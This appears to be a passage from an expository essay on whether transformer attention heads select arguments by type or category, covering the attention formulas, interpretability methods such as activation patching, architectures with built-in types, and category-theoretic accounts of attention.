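# Does transformer attention implement types and categories, and how could that be tested?

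## The claim, and how an attention head works

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use it. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head determines which earlier tokens to read from and what to copy from them. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers with 96 heads each.

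Some heads behave in ways a person can recognise. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes one such head, head 19 of layer 35 in Llama-70B, an 80-layer language model from Meta. In the paper's example, the model receives the list "Cherry, Knife, Pants, Ambulance" and the instruction to find the fruit. At the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, the head attends to "Cherry". When the list is "Binder, Peach, Watch, Scooter, Phone" and the instruction is to find the vehicle, the same head attends to "Scooter". The two words have little in common and appear at different positions in their lists, but each belongs to the kind the instruction names.

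The example suggests a general thesis, that attention heads work like functions with typed arguments. In many programming languages, a programmer can declare that a function accepts only dates, and the compiler then rejects any program that passes it a colour. If the thesis is right, a head's query encodes the type of argument it needs, and each token's key encodes that token's type. The idea predates the experiments on Llama. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio describe a key as both a name and a type, a query as the specification of an expected type, and each head as one typed argument of a function. An ordinary neuron takes its inputs from a fixed set of neurons in the previous layer, whereas attention selects which object fills an argument while the network runs. Goyal and Bengio don't claim that existing attention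 has a full type system, and they list discrete types and hard choices of argument among the features it lacks.

If heads select by kind, a short rule could describe what a head does across thousands of inputs, and people could check the rule as they check a program. Such checks have already proved useful on small models. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers under constraints that let them convert the finished network into Python code. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, examined one such program, which counts how often each value occurs in a short list. It answered every sampled test case correctly, but an automated search for rule violations then found that it returned six for a list of seven 4s. The cause was visible in the code. The program counted to seven correctly, but its list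 of possible answers ended at six because no training example had needed a seven. Five models retrained with larger counts gave the right answer on all 335,922 inputs in the range that Lee and colleagues checked.

Nobody can run that kind of check on Llama-70B as it stands, because its training imposed no such constraints. But with a rule for the fruit-finding head, researchers could at least ask questions that have definite answers, such as what the head does with a tomato or a list that contains no fruit.

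### One head, step by step

Each token position in a transformer has a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table, and each layer adds its output, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). In GPT-3 the stream has 12,288 components, and there is no reason to expect any one of them to mean anything by itself. Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers* compares the stream to an opaque data structure, which other code can query and update but cannot inspect directly. By layer 35, the vector at "Cherry" may therefore hold much more than the word's identity, including anything earlier layers have added about cherries being fruit.

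Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$. A head has four weight matrices, which stay fixed after training, and three of them turn this vector into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query encodes what the head searches for from position $i$, the key encodes what position $i$ offers for matching, and the value encodes what position $i$ passes on when matched. All three have far fewer components than the stream. In GPT-3, each has 128.

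To score position $j$ as a source of information for position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ and scales it. The result is the attention logit:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. If the components of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with 128 components its typical size is about 11. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large would push the next step into a region where the network hardly learns, so they divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which brings the variance back to 1.

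The next step is the softmax, which turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

The sum runs only over positions up to $i$, because a language model that predicts the next token must not read tokens that come later. The head then averages the values with these weights, and its fourth matrix converts the average back to the size of the residual stream:

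$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

The head adds $o_i$ to the stream at position $i$, and the other heads in the layer do the same in parallel.

To illustrate the softmax with made-up numbers, suppose that at the end of the fruit prompt the logit for "Cherry" is 5 and the logits for "Knife", "Pants" and "Ambulance" are 1 each, ignoring all other tokens. "Cherry" then receives a weight of about 0.95, and the other three share the rest. If "Cherry" is removed from the list, "Knife", "Pants" and "Ambulance" receive a third each, although none of them is a fruit. Adding 10 to every logit would not change the weights, since they depend only on the differences between logits.

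The softmax compares candidates with each other rather than testing each one against a yes-or-no condition. A head can still approximate such a test if an uninformative token, such as the start-of-text marker, has a logit high enough to receive the attention weight when nothing else matches. Friedman and colleagues built this behaviour into their constrained models, where a head attends to the first token if no key matches, but an ordinary model would have to learn it.

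The formulas above leave out word order. Llama includes it by adjusting queries and keys according to position before taking their dot product, so two tokens with the same content can receive different logits at different distances from the query token.

### Where a head reads and what it moves

Substituting the definitions of query, key and value into the last two steps gives a form in which the four matrices appear only in two pairs:

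$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} (W_Q^{\top} W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, (W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

The query-key product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ determines which tokens the head reads from, and the value-output product $W_O W_V$ determines what information it moves from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable and illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose we run a model once, record every head's attention weights, and then run it again with the attention weights frozen at those values. In the small attention-only models they studied, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because the only nonlinear step is computing the attention weights.

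The separation causes errors, which Elhage and colleagues found in the weights of one-layer models. A head that attends from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep" can raise the probability of "mind" and "bay" as the next word, which helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the head moves the same information from "keep" in both cases, so it also raises the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

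The thesis about typed arguments therefore requires any matching of kinds to happen in the query-key part. Evidence that a head selects by kind doesn't show what information it then passes on. After finding the fruit, the head might pass on the word's identity (which the model needs to answer "Cherry"), the fact that it names a fruit, or only its place in the list.

The formulas do not favour the typed reading over others either. *Attention as Binding* (2025) describes the same matrices as a scheme of roles and fillers: the key extracts the role that a token plays, such as subject or object, the value supplies the filler, and the attention weight measures how strongly the role sought by the query binds to a stored one. According to the paper, this description fits best when the keys are nearly orthogonal and attention is concentrated on a few tokens. It is compatible with the typed description,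 because $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ is just a learned table of interactions. Training might fill that table with a test for fruit, a preference for words that often occur near the word "fruit", or a preference for the previous token. Elhage and colleagues found heads with the last of these, which is a preference based on position. Determining which of these a given head has learned requires examining its trained weights and its behaviour.

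### Three meanings of "categorical"

The literature on attention uses the word "categorical" in three unrelated ways, and a title that contains it may promise any of them.

In everyday use, a category is a class of things. Sen Sharma and colleagues built their lists from such categories, including fruits, vehicles and kitchen appliances. A class can contain individuals or other classes, and *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) investigates how models represent these hierarchies across their layers, using cases such as Babe Ruth falling under "baseball player".

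A mathematician is more likely to think of category theory, in which a category consists of objects and arrows between them. The arrows must compose associatively, and each object must have an identity arrow. *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (2025) offers a "categorical framework" for transformers in this sense. An endofunctor maps a category to itself and preserves composition and identities. The paper uses the idea to describe the linear maps that produce queries, keys and values. Those maps are linear whatever the weights are, so this part of the description applies to a network with random weights as well as a trained one.

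In statistics and programming, a categorical variable takes its value from a fixed set of labels, as opposed to being a number. Friedman and colleagues use "categorical" in this sense when they divide their attention heads into two kinds. A categorical head applies a learned matching rule, selects exactly one position and copies a label from it. A numerical head adds up numbers from all the positions that match. In the counting task that Lee and colleagues examined, the input 1, 5, 1, 2 requires the output 2, 1, 2, 1. The program treats the input symbols as labels and keeps a numerical count of each.

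Category theory can supply a language for stating whether attention heads select by class, but describing a head in that language does not show that it distinguishes fruit from vehicles. Discreteness is more relevant, because a programming language's type check either passes or fails, while softmax weights vary by degrees. A head could track the class of fruit quite reliably and still score a cherry higher than an olive.

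### Probes, ablation and activation patching

The obvious evidence about a head is its attention pattern, the weights $A_{ij}$ it produces on a given text. Attention patterns are easy to display but can mislead. Friedman and colleagues make the same criticism of probes, and say both give partial insight at best. Sen Sharma and colleagues share the worry about patterns, and they chose heads by their effect on the model's answer, regardless of what the attention looked like.

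A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal vectors. To probe for fruit, they would record the residual stream at a few hundred nouns, label each noun as fruit or not, train the classifier on some of them and measure its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain the information, but the model may not use it.

Ablation means disabling a component, or replacing its output with an uninformative value, to see what the model loses. Sen Sharma and colleagues ablate a head by letting the last token read only the marker at the start of the text through it, then test whether the model can still find the fruit. If accuracy falls, but stays high when they instead disable the same number of randomly chosen heads, the model was relying on the original heads. But it may have relied on them for something other than category, such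 as locating the list.

Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run of a model with the corresponding vector from another run. Sen Sharma and colleagues do this with the two prompts from the beginning. In the source run, the model has to find a fruit among a cherry, a knife, pants and an ambulance, and the researchers save the query of head 19 in layer 35 at the last token. In the destination run, the model has to find a vehicle among a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone, and the head attends to the scooter. The researchers then repeat the destination run with the saved query in place of the head's own, and they report that the head now attends to the peach.

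The saved query contained something that distinguishes a peach from a binder, a watch, a scooter and a phone. It cannot have been the answer itself, because the word "peach" did not occur in the source prompt. It could have been the category of fruit, a general resemblance to cherries, or edibility, since the peach is the only edible item on the list.

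## What a type is, and what attention with real types looks like

Even if the query saved from the fruit prompt encodes the category of fruit, fruit may not be a type for that head. In logic and programming, a type is a category that also determines which arguments a function accepts and what the function returns. A full type system has five parts.

1. An inventory of types, such as Fruit, Citrus, Drink and Vehicle.
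2. An assignment of types to terms. "Cherry" has the type Fruit and "truck" has the type Vehicle.
3. An application rule. A function from A to B accepts only an A and yields a B. If *juice* is a function from Fruit to Drink, then *juice(cherry)* is a Drink.
4. Rejection of mismatches. The expression *juice(truck)* has no type, and the system refuses it.
5. Subtyping. If Citrus is a subtype of Fruit, every function that accepts a Fruit also accepts a lemon. The converse fails, so a function that grates the zest of a Citrus need not accept a cherry.

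Logicians write the application rule with its conditions above a line and its conclusion below:

$$\frac{f : A \to B \qquad a : A}{f(a) : B}$$

The type of a result determines which functions can take it as an argument. A function that bottles drinks can take *juice(cherry)*, but not a cherry. Every type system must reject arguments of the wrong type, though many simple ones have no subtyping. A system that accepted *juice(truck)* whenever no fruit was available would implement only a preference for fruit, which is weaker than a type.

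Some definitions of a transformer already mention types, but in a sense too coarse to help here. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) calls a sequence of layers well-typed if each layer outputs vectors with the number of components that the next layer takes as input. Every working transformer is well-typed in this sense, and the residual-stream vectors for "cherry" and "truck" have the same type because they have the same number of components.

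### Clusters, roles and identities

A head can appear to select by type when it responds to similarity, to a role or to the identity of a token.

Similar things form a cluster, and membership in a cluster comes in degrees. "Cherry" may lie close to "plum" in a model's vectors, but also to "orchard", "blossom" and "pie", because the words occur in similar texts. This closeness doesn't determine what can combine with what. A head that scores tokens by their distance from a typical fruit would agree with a type test on "apple" and "pear", but it might score "orchard" above "olive", even though an olive is a fruit and an orchard is not.

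A grammatical or semantic role belongs to a word's occurrence in a sentence. In "the dog chased the cat", the dog is the chaser, and in "the cat chased the dog" it is the one chased, but it is an animal both times. Roles and types can interact, since "chase" normally takes an animal in both roles. Evidence that a head finds a verb's subject is still evidence about roles, and we can infer little from it about whether the head distinguishes animals from furniture.

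A type has to treat different tokens alike. A function that takes a Fruit, for example, must accept both "cherry" and "peach". Matching by identity can be as strict as any type check without meeting this requirement. In the counting program that Lee and colleagues examined, the rule for an input of 4 accepts only a key of 4. The rule is discrete, but it involves no class with more than one member.

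### The argument that attention heads have typed arguments

In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio compare attention heads to typed arguments. They reach this comparison by considering a network whose modules receive and output sets of objects, each with a key and a value.

1. An object's key serves both as its name and as its type.
2. A query specifies the type that a computation expects. They call it a "distributed type", since a vector specifies it.
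3. When an object's key matches the query of a given head, the object can fill the corresponding argument of the computation.
4. The same computation can therefore run on any object that fits, much as a function in a program runs on any variable of the right type.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which is also the easiest to doubt. A name picks out one object, while a type covers every member of a class. A key vector can hold both kinds of information, so when a head finds "Cherry", the match alone doesn't show whether the query matched the name or the type. Type may also not be enough to pick out the right argument. A function that computes the travel time between two cities takes two arguments of the same type, so the heads must use something besides type to identify which city is the origin.

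The third premise treats matching as yes-or-no, but a dot product gives a degree of match. Goyal and Bengio therefore call the binding soft, and count discrete types and hard choices among the features still missing. They also want a stronger inference mechanism that could work out which modules and variables belong together in a given context, instead of only matching types. Given these concessions, the argument supports the comparison with argument slots much better than the comparison with a type system.

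It also covers only the input side of the application rule. A typed function guarantees something about its result, and none of the four premises provides such a guarantee. Goyal and Bengio suggest that the information a head passes on should include the key, name or type of its source, so that the receiving module can tell where it came from. They offer this as a sensible design, but a head in an ordinary language model may not have learned it.

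*Speculations about Transformers and Compositionality*, an undated list of theses, raises a related objection. The meaning of a sentence is a function of the meanings of its parts, and according to the list, humans have a dedicated mechanism for computing that function while transformers have none. If so, attention only partly makes up for the missing mechanism, which might help explain why some heads follow syntactic connections. The claim about humans is shaky, and nobody has established it, according to the list's own footnote. Another footnote says that transformers might cope without a new mechanism, and that the prediction is only about which line of development will prove more feasible.

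The part of the objection that concerns transformers is harder to dismiss. A head averages value vectors and applies a fixed linear map, and nothing in that operation takes *juice* and *cherry* and returns a drink. But after attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward network, which processes the vector at each position separately and can compute nonlinear functions. In the most plausible version of the thesis, therefore, heads fetch arguments and feed-forward networks apply functions to them. This is at least possible, because one of the architectures described below does it.

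### What softmax does with a mismatch

Take a head whose query asks for a fruit, and suppose the logits are 4 for "apple", 2.4 for "tomato", 0 for "truck" and 1 for the start-of-text token. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 11.0, 1 and 2.7, which add up to 69.3. Dividing each by the total gives the attention weights:

| Token | Logit | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| apple | 4 | 0.79 |
| tomato | 2.4 | 0.16 |
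| truck | 0 | 0.01 |
| start token | 1 | 0.04 |

This looks much like selection by type, with the tomato as a borderline case. A type assignment would have to either include the tomato or exclude it. With softmax, the tomato's weight depends on the rest of the list. If we remove the apple, that weight rises from 0.16 to about 0.75, although the tomato's logit hasn't changed.

Now suppose the list contains no fruit, only a truck and a bus with logits of 0, and the start token still has a logit of 1. The truck and the bus each receive a weight of 0.21, and the start token receives 0.58, so 42% of the weight goes to vehicles in response to a request for fruit. A type checker would stop with an error here, but softmax always distributes all of the weight, and the start token takes only part of it.

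The weight the start token absorbs depends on the number of wrong candidates. If the list held twenty vehicles with logits of 0, the start token's weight would drop to 0.12. Training could compensate by raising its logit. At a logit of about 3.64, the start token would take 0.95 of the weight when the only other candidates are the truck and the bus. But it would also take 0.36 in the original list, where the apple's weight would fall from 0.79 to 0.52.

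Widening the gaps between the logits works better. If we multiply every logit in the original examples by five, the apple receives more than 0.999 of the weight in the first list and the start token receives 0.987 in the second. A head with gaps that wide would behave almost exactly like a type check on these two lists. The tomato would still be a problem, because it would receive almost no weight beside an apple and almost all the weight in a list without an apple.

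Later layers could in principle learn to treat a large contribution from the start token as a sign that the head found nothing, but this would have to come from training because it isn't built into the architecture.

### Architectures with types built in

Several groups have built types, or something close to them, into attention. Their designs differ mainly in how they assign types to tokens and how they block mismatches.

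The constrained models of Friedman and colleagues block mismatches with a table. Each categorical head reads exactly one variable as its query and one as its key, and compares them through a matrix of zeros and ones:

$$S = (x W_Q)\, W_{\text{predicate}}\, (x W_K)^{\top}$$

Every row of $W_{\text{predicate}}$ contains a single 1, so each query value matches exactly one key value, and every score is 0 or 1. If several positions match, the head attends to the closest.

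Such a head can select a fruit only if some variable has "fruit" as one of its values. In the synthetic tasks the input variables hold tokens and positions, so no such class exists. But Friedman and colleagues also trained a model to label people, places and organisations in Reuters news articles, and let it learn its own word classes. One class contains Australia, France, Spain and England. Another contains Toronto, Baltimore and Boston together with the surname Akram, and a third has "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match". These classes are discrete, but a person would name only some of them. One head selects the previous token by position alone and reads that token's class as the value, which helps the program label a word as a location when it follows "at" or "In".

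The program did better than a standard transformer on this task, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1 against 70.5. Standard transformers usually did better on the algorithmic tasks, and in the hardest setting the accuracy gap exceeded 50%. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of training discrete choices, since they could write a perfect program by hand for many of the tasks.

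Lee and colleagues measured how much accuracy can be lost when soft choices become discrete. Partway through training on addition, one soft model got 90.50% of complete answers right, but the program extracted from it got all the answer digits right in only 14.16% of cases. Summarising an ordinary head as a yes-or-no rule could cause a similar loss, because the head's usefulness may depend on differences of degree that the rule discards.

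Exact selection doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Lee and colleagues traced a program meant to list values in order of frequency. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one operation correctly counted four 4s, but the final classifier used that count badly. For second place, it subtracted 8.6 from the score of 3, the right answer, and only 1.4 from the score of 4, so the program listed 4 twice.

#### Learned types with a threshold

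Gondal, Rahaman and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Inference with Neural Interpreters*, took their inspiration from typed programming languages and let the network learn its own types. The inputs are vectors that represent images or patches of images. A small network assigns each input $i$ a type vector $t_i$ of length one, and each function $u$ in the model has a signature $s_u$, also a vector of length one. The function may access the input only if the cosine similarity $s_u \cdot t_i$ exceeds a threshold. Their compatibility is then

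$$\tilde{C}_{ui} = \exp\left(-\frac{1 - s_u \cdot t_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a learned width, and below the threshold it is exactly zero. The model normalises these numbers across functions and multiplies each attention weight inside function $u$ by the compatibilities of both inputs involved. Two inputs can therefore exchange information inside a function only if the function admits both. An input that no function admits passes through the layer unchanged, so a mismatch has no effect and raises no error.

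Nothing forces the learned types to differ. If all the types and signatures drifted to one point, every function would accept every input. Gondal and colleagues found they could prevent this by fixing the signatures at random values before training, which pushes the type network to spread its outputs among those values.

In one experiment, they trained the model on 20 formulas built from fuzzy versions of "and", "or" and "not", then adapted it to 10 new ones. Training only the output tokens for the new formulas explained 92.0% of the variance in the targets. Also training the type-matching parameters raised this to 98.6%, and training everything raised it to 99.5%. So most of the remaining improvement came from rerouting inputs to functions the model had already learned.

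The results on visual puzzles were more mixed. The model beat a standard vision transformer on all six test sets, but its accuracy fell from 79.9% to 20.0% when the puzzles used combinations of rule, object and attribute that were absent from training. Guessing among the eight possible answers would give 12.5%.

Under the definition at the start of this section, these learned types are clusters with a hard boundary. A function accepts whatever lies close enough to its signature. It has no declared type for its result, and the network infers a new type vector before the next round of functions.

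#### Separate projections for each type

Graph transformers apply attention to networks of linked items, and there the data often come with types attached. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Graph Transformer*, worked with an academic graph of 179 million nodes, each of which is a paper, author, institution, venue or field of study. Their model has a separate key projection and a separate query projection for each node type, and a further matrix for each type of link. The score for a link $e$ from source $s$ to target $t$ is

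$$\frac{K_{\tau(s)}(s)\; W_{e}\; Q_{\tau(t)}(t)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} \cdot \mu$$

where $\tau$ gives a node's type and $\mu$ is a learned weight for the combination of source type, link type and target type. "First author of" and "second author of" both connect an author to a paper, so they share their projections and differ only in the link matrix and in $\mu$.

Here the types are discrete, known in advance and impossible for the model to ignore. They determine how the model compares two nodes, but the model doesn't reject any pair because of its types. The graph determines which nodes are linked, and the softmax over a node's neighbours sums to one as usual. The design is still in use. *What Carries Architectural Signal?* (2026) applies it to software projects, where a folder that contains a file can receive a different attention weight from a file that depends on another file.

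In *Relational Graph Transformer*, Dwivedi, Jaladi and colleagues (2025) moved the type into the token itself. They represent each database row by five components, including a learned vector for its table, and combine them before attention. They report better results than the *Heterogeneous Graph Transformer* without extra computation. The two models differ in several other ways, so the improvement may not come from this treatment of types. Still, the results show that a model can do well when type is just one of several things encoded in a vector, as any type information in a language model would be.

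#### Masks and binary matrices

A mask can reject a pair of tokens completely. *Relational Transformer* (Ranjan, Hudovernik et al., 2025) treats every cell of a database as a token and uses the database's structure to decide which other cells it can attend to. In one kind of layer, a cell can attend only to cells in the same column, such as other customers' ages. In another, it can attend only to cells in its own row and in the rows that its row refers to, and in a third, only to cells in the rows that refer to its own. For every other pair, the model replaces the logit with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero, so the pair gets zero attention weight.

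In the earlier example, a mask that excluded the truck and the bus would give the start token a weight of exactly 1, however many vehicles were on the list. The mask must leave at least one candidate, because otherwise the softmax would divide zero by zero.

The mask doesn't depend on what a cell contains. If someone had typed a colour into the age column, the other cells in that column could still attend to it. Ranjan and colleagues also include a layer in which any cell can attend to any other. *PluRel* (2026) pretrains the same architecture on synthetic databases and keeps that layer, but the blocks of *RT-J* (2026), a successor, contain only the three masked kinds of attention.

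In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), Ito, Puri and colleagues come closest to building a typed function. Their model evaluates logical expressions built from 1 (true), 0 (false), AND, OR and NOT. They wrote the query and key matrices by hand, using only zeros and ones. The tokens 1 and 0 share a dimension, and therefore a type, while each operator has its own dimension. The matrices let operands interact with operators, and operators with themselves. Every other pair scores zero, and the score stays at zero because the model has no softmax.

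To evaluate ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), the model first finds the innermost brackets. Attention gathers 1, OR and 0 at the position of OR, and gathers NOT and 0 at the position of NOT. A feed-forward network then looks up the two answers, which are both 1. A second pass evaluates (1 AND 1) and returns 1. Each result is itself an operand, so the next operator can take it as input, as the application rule requires. Ito and colleagues prove that the handwritten version is correct for well-formed expressions of any depth. A 280-parameter version that started from random weights learned to do the same from expressions of depth one and two.

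The proof assumes that every input is well-formed, so it doesn't cover expressions such as (1 OR), where an operand is missing. Attention would gather the two tokens as usual, and only the feed-forward network could reject the expression. Even so, a model whose types are known by construction could serve as a positive control for tests of typed selection. None of these architectures includes subtyping.

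### Five claims about ordinary heads

An ordinary language model has none of these devices. A head applies the same query and key matrices to every token, and its mask hides only later tokens. If the fruit-finding head in Llama-70B uses types, training produced them. The thesis that training produces types contains five claims of increasing strength, and evidence for one does not establish the stronger ones.

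1. *Categories are decodable.* The model's internal vectors contain information about what kind of thing a token names. A probe supports this claim if it learns from some nouns to recognise fruits and then succeeds on nouns it has never seen.
2. *Attention tracks categories.* A head gives more weight to members of the requested category than to other items. Support would come from attention weights over many lists that vary the words and their order, so that position or a favourite word cannot explain the pattern.
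3. *Categories cause selection.* If researchers change only the category information in a query or a key, the head reads from a different item, and the model's answer changes to match. Activation patching can provide this evidence if the patch carries little besides the category.
4. *The selection generalises beyond similarity and wording.* Asked for a fruit, the head chooses an olive over an orchard, even if "orchard" lies closer to "fruit" in the model's vectors. It makes the same choice when the request comes as a paraphrase or in another language.
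5. *The selection obeys the laws of a type system or ontology.* Wrong items receive almost no weight, however many there are and whether or not a right one is present. A request for an animal admits every bird, and a request for a vehicle admits no fruit. For the full comparison with a typed function, what the head passes on must also have a type that the next computation can rely on.

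## Descriptions of attention from category theory and formal semantics

All five claims are about what training has produced in a head. Several mathematical works describe attention without examining any trained head, and some of their terms (categories, sorts, concepts, roles) make the claims sound already established. Whether each work supports any of the claims depends on what it uses these terms to refer to.

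### Categories, arrows and functors

Train journeys form a category. The objects are stations, and the arrows, also called morphisms, are journeys from one station to another. Two journeys compose if the second starts where the first ends, so Leeds to York and York to Hull make a journey from Leeds to Hull. Staying at a station is that station's identity arrow.

A functor maps one category to another and preserves identities and composition. For example, distance is a functor from train journeys to a category with a single object, whose arrows are numbers that compose by addition. Staying put has distance zero, and the distance of a combined journey is the sum of the distances of its parts. The fare is not a functor if a through ticket costs less than two separate tickets.

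The objects of a category can be classes of things, but they don't have to be. For example, the types of a programming language form a category whose arrows are functions, such as *juice* from Fruit to Drink. A category-theoretic account of attention could therefore describe semantic types, but only if its objects were types like Fruit and Vehicle.

### Attention as maps between vector spaces

In *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor*, the objects are vector spaces instead, and the arrows are linear maps.

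The main construction treats the weights as a second input. An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ is a pair $(P, f)$, where $P$ is a space of possible parameters and

$$f : P \otimes X \to Y$$

is linear in the parameters and in the input separately. For an attention head, $P$ contains every possible choice of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and $f$ returns the queries, keys and values of a whole sequence. The paper's first theorem states that this is a valid arrow, that such arrows compose, and that the construction induces an endofunctor on the category of vector spaces. The second states that stacking layers builds the "free monad" on this endofunctor, which is roughly the most general structure that contains any number of repetitions of it.

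The theorems assume a fixed sequence length and leave out softmax, layer normalisation (which rescales the residual-stream vectors) and the matching of queries with keys, which is the step that matters most for typed selection. An attention logit is not a linear function of the sequence even before the softmax, because doubling every residual-stream vector quadruples every logit, but a later part of the paper presents the query-key product as a linear map.

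The endofunctor proof also seems to have a gap. An endofunctor $F$ must turn an arrow from $X$ to $X'$ into an arrow from $F(X)$ to $F(X')$. The arrow in the paper's appendix starts at $P \otimes X$ instead, so two such arrows can't be composed. This problem carries over to the second theorem, but not to the result that queries, keys and values form a parametric linear map.

### The random-weights objection

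Even if someone repaired the proof, the theorem would hold for every choice of weights, random or trained, so nothing about learning would follow from it.

The same paper proves a symmetry that shows this more concretely. If we ignore word order and swap "Cherry" and "Knife" in a list, their queries, keys and values swap too. The proof relies only on a head applying the same matrices to each token separately, so the result holds for any choice of matrices.

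A description that follows from the architecture is true whether or not training has produced types, so confirming it is not evidence either way. To support a claim about what a network has learned, a description has to imply something that a network with random weights would probably fail to do.

This objection also applies to a bolder claim by Villani and McBurney (2024), in *The Topos of Transformer Networks*, who do include the softmax. They split attention into two steps. Write $X$ for the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, and $A_X$ for the attention weights computed from it. The first step chooses a linear function, and the second applies it to the same input:

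$$\text{choose}(X) = \left(Z \mapsto A_X Z W_V^{\top}\right), \qquad \text{eval}(X, g) = g(X)$$

A feed-forward network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, computes a function made of linear pieces. Villani and McBurney place such networks in a category of piecewise-linear functions. The "choose" step outputs a function, so describing it requires a category in which spaces of functions are also objects. They use a larger category, called a topos, that has this property. A topos supports higher-order logic, which can make statements about functions and properties as well as individuals. Villani and McBurney conclude that transformers are "higher-order reasoners".

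The split is useful and agrees with the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues in which freezing the attention weights leaves a linear function. But the logic of a topos is a language mathematicians use to make statements about its objects and arrows. A transformer doesn't draw inferences in that language just because it is one of the arrows, and a transformer with random weights belongs to the same topos.

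Villani and McBurney define a logical language for a single network, with "sorts", which logicians often call types. The sorts are the network's numerical inputs and its output, so Fruit isn't one of them. A learned category could instead correspond to one of the language's relation symbols, each of which is true when a particular neuron is active. If some neuron were active for all fruits and nothing else, its symbol would express the predicate "is a fruit". Villani and McBurney report no experiments testing whether any neuron does this. They conjecture that other architectures with a "choose" and an "eval" step would perform well. That performance would depend on training, but an architecture could perform well without learning any types.

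### Using the formalism to compare designs

Two other works in category theory did train models. In *On the Anatomy of Attention*, Khatri, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024) draw architectures as string diagrams, in which wires are spaces of numbers and boxes are continuous functions. Some boxes stand for a learnable function that can approximate any other. Their main addition is a rule that they can replace such a box with any specific function, or any combination of boxes, that has the same inputs and outputs. With this rule they derive the attention of Vaswani and colleagues from an earlier translation model, and then linear attention, a variant that needs less computation.

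They also used the rule to enumerate designs. They took the components that compute and apply attention in the standard and linear versions, added one that merges two streams of data, and listed every combination of up to five components. Removing redundant combinations left 14 mechanisms. They trained models with each mechanism, using one to five layers, on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. All 14 performed comparably. The gap between the best and the worst was smaller than the variation in any single model's performance as they tuned its training settings.

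Khatri and colleagues offer two readings. The first is that popular explanations of attention, even if locally correct, don't explain why transformers work, because any expressive way of exchanging data between tokens would work too. The second is that structure does matter, since one variant slightly outperformed standard attention and the advantage might hold at larger scale. The first reading would weaken an argument that transformers succeed because their heads have typed arguments. A particular model's heads could still have typed arguments, though, because two models can predict text equally well by different internal means. The experiment is also a weak test of whether comparing queries with keys is necessary, because both the standard and linear designs do it.

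Mahadevan's lecture slides, *Kan Extension and TopoCoend Transformers*, take token positions as the objects, with an arrow from position $s$ to position $t$ if $s \le t$. The arrows therefore record which tokens a head may read from, and they would be the same for a list of fruits and a list of vehicles.

A Kan extension takes a functor $F$ defined on one category and extends it to another, usually larger, which Mahadevan compares to fitting a curve through known points. One version has the formula

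$$\mathrm{Lan}_K F(d) = \int^{c} D(Kc, d) \otimes F(c)$$

where $K$ maps the first category into the second, $D$. Mahadevan reads $D(Kc, d)$ as a learned attention score, $F(c)$ as the feature vector of token $c$, and the integral sign as a sum. The formula then looks like a head's weighted average of values.

As it stands, this is an analogy. In the formula, $F(c)$ is an object of a category, such as a whole vector space, while in attention it is a single vector. The scores would also have to respect composition. If they are numbers between 0 and 1, one natural form of that law is

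$$w(a,b) \cdot w(b,c) \le w(a,c)$$

A head that always attends to the previous token violates this law. The weight between neighbouring tokens is close to 1, so the product over two steps is also close to 1, but the direct weight between tokens two places apart is close to 0. Elhage and colleagues found heads of this kind, so learned attention weights don't obey the law in general.

The analogy did suggest new architectures, and Mahadevan compares them by perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text for which lower is better.

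| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 135 | 164 | 230 |
| TopoCoend, which averages over nearby tokens in a learned space | 131 | 161 | 215 |
| Kan extension, which averages over tokens and adjacent pairs | 139 | 161 | 216 |

The differences are modest, and the slides give a single figure for each model and dataset. The Kan extension models also ran about half as fast on the Penn Treebank. At most, these results are evidence about which design predicts text better. Neither Mahadevan nor Khatri and colleagues predict what any head will learn to select.

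### Assigning a property to each component

Other formalisms start by assigning meanings to vectors. In *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026), each vector refers to an object and each component stands for a property. The number in a component is the value of that property for the object. Each entry of a weight matrix specifies which property an input property implies, and how strongly.

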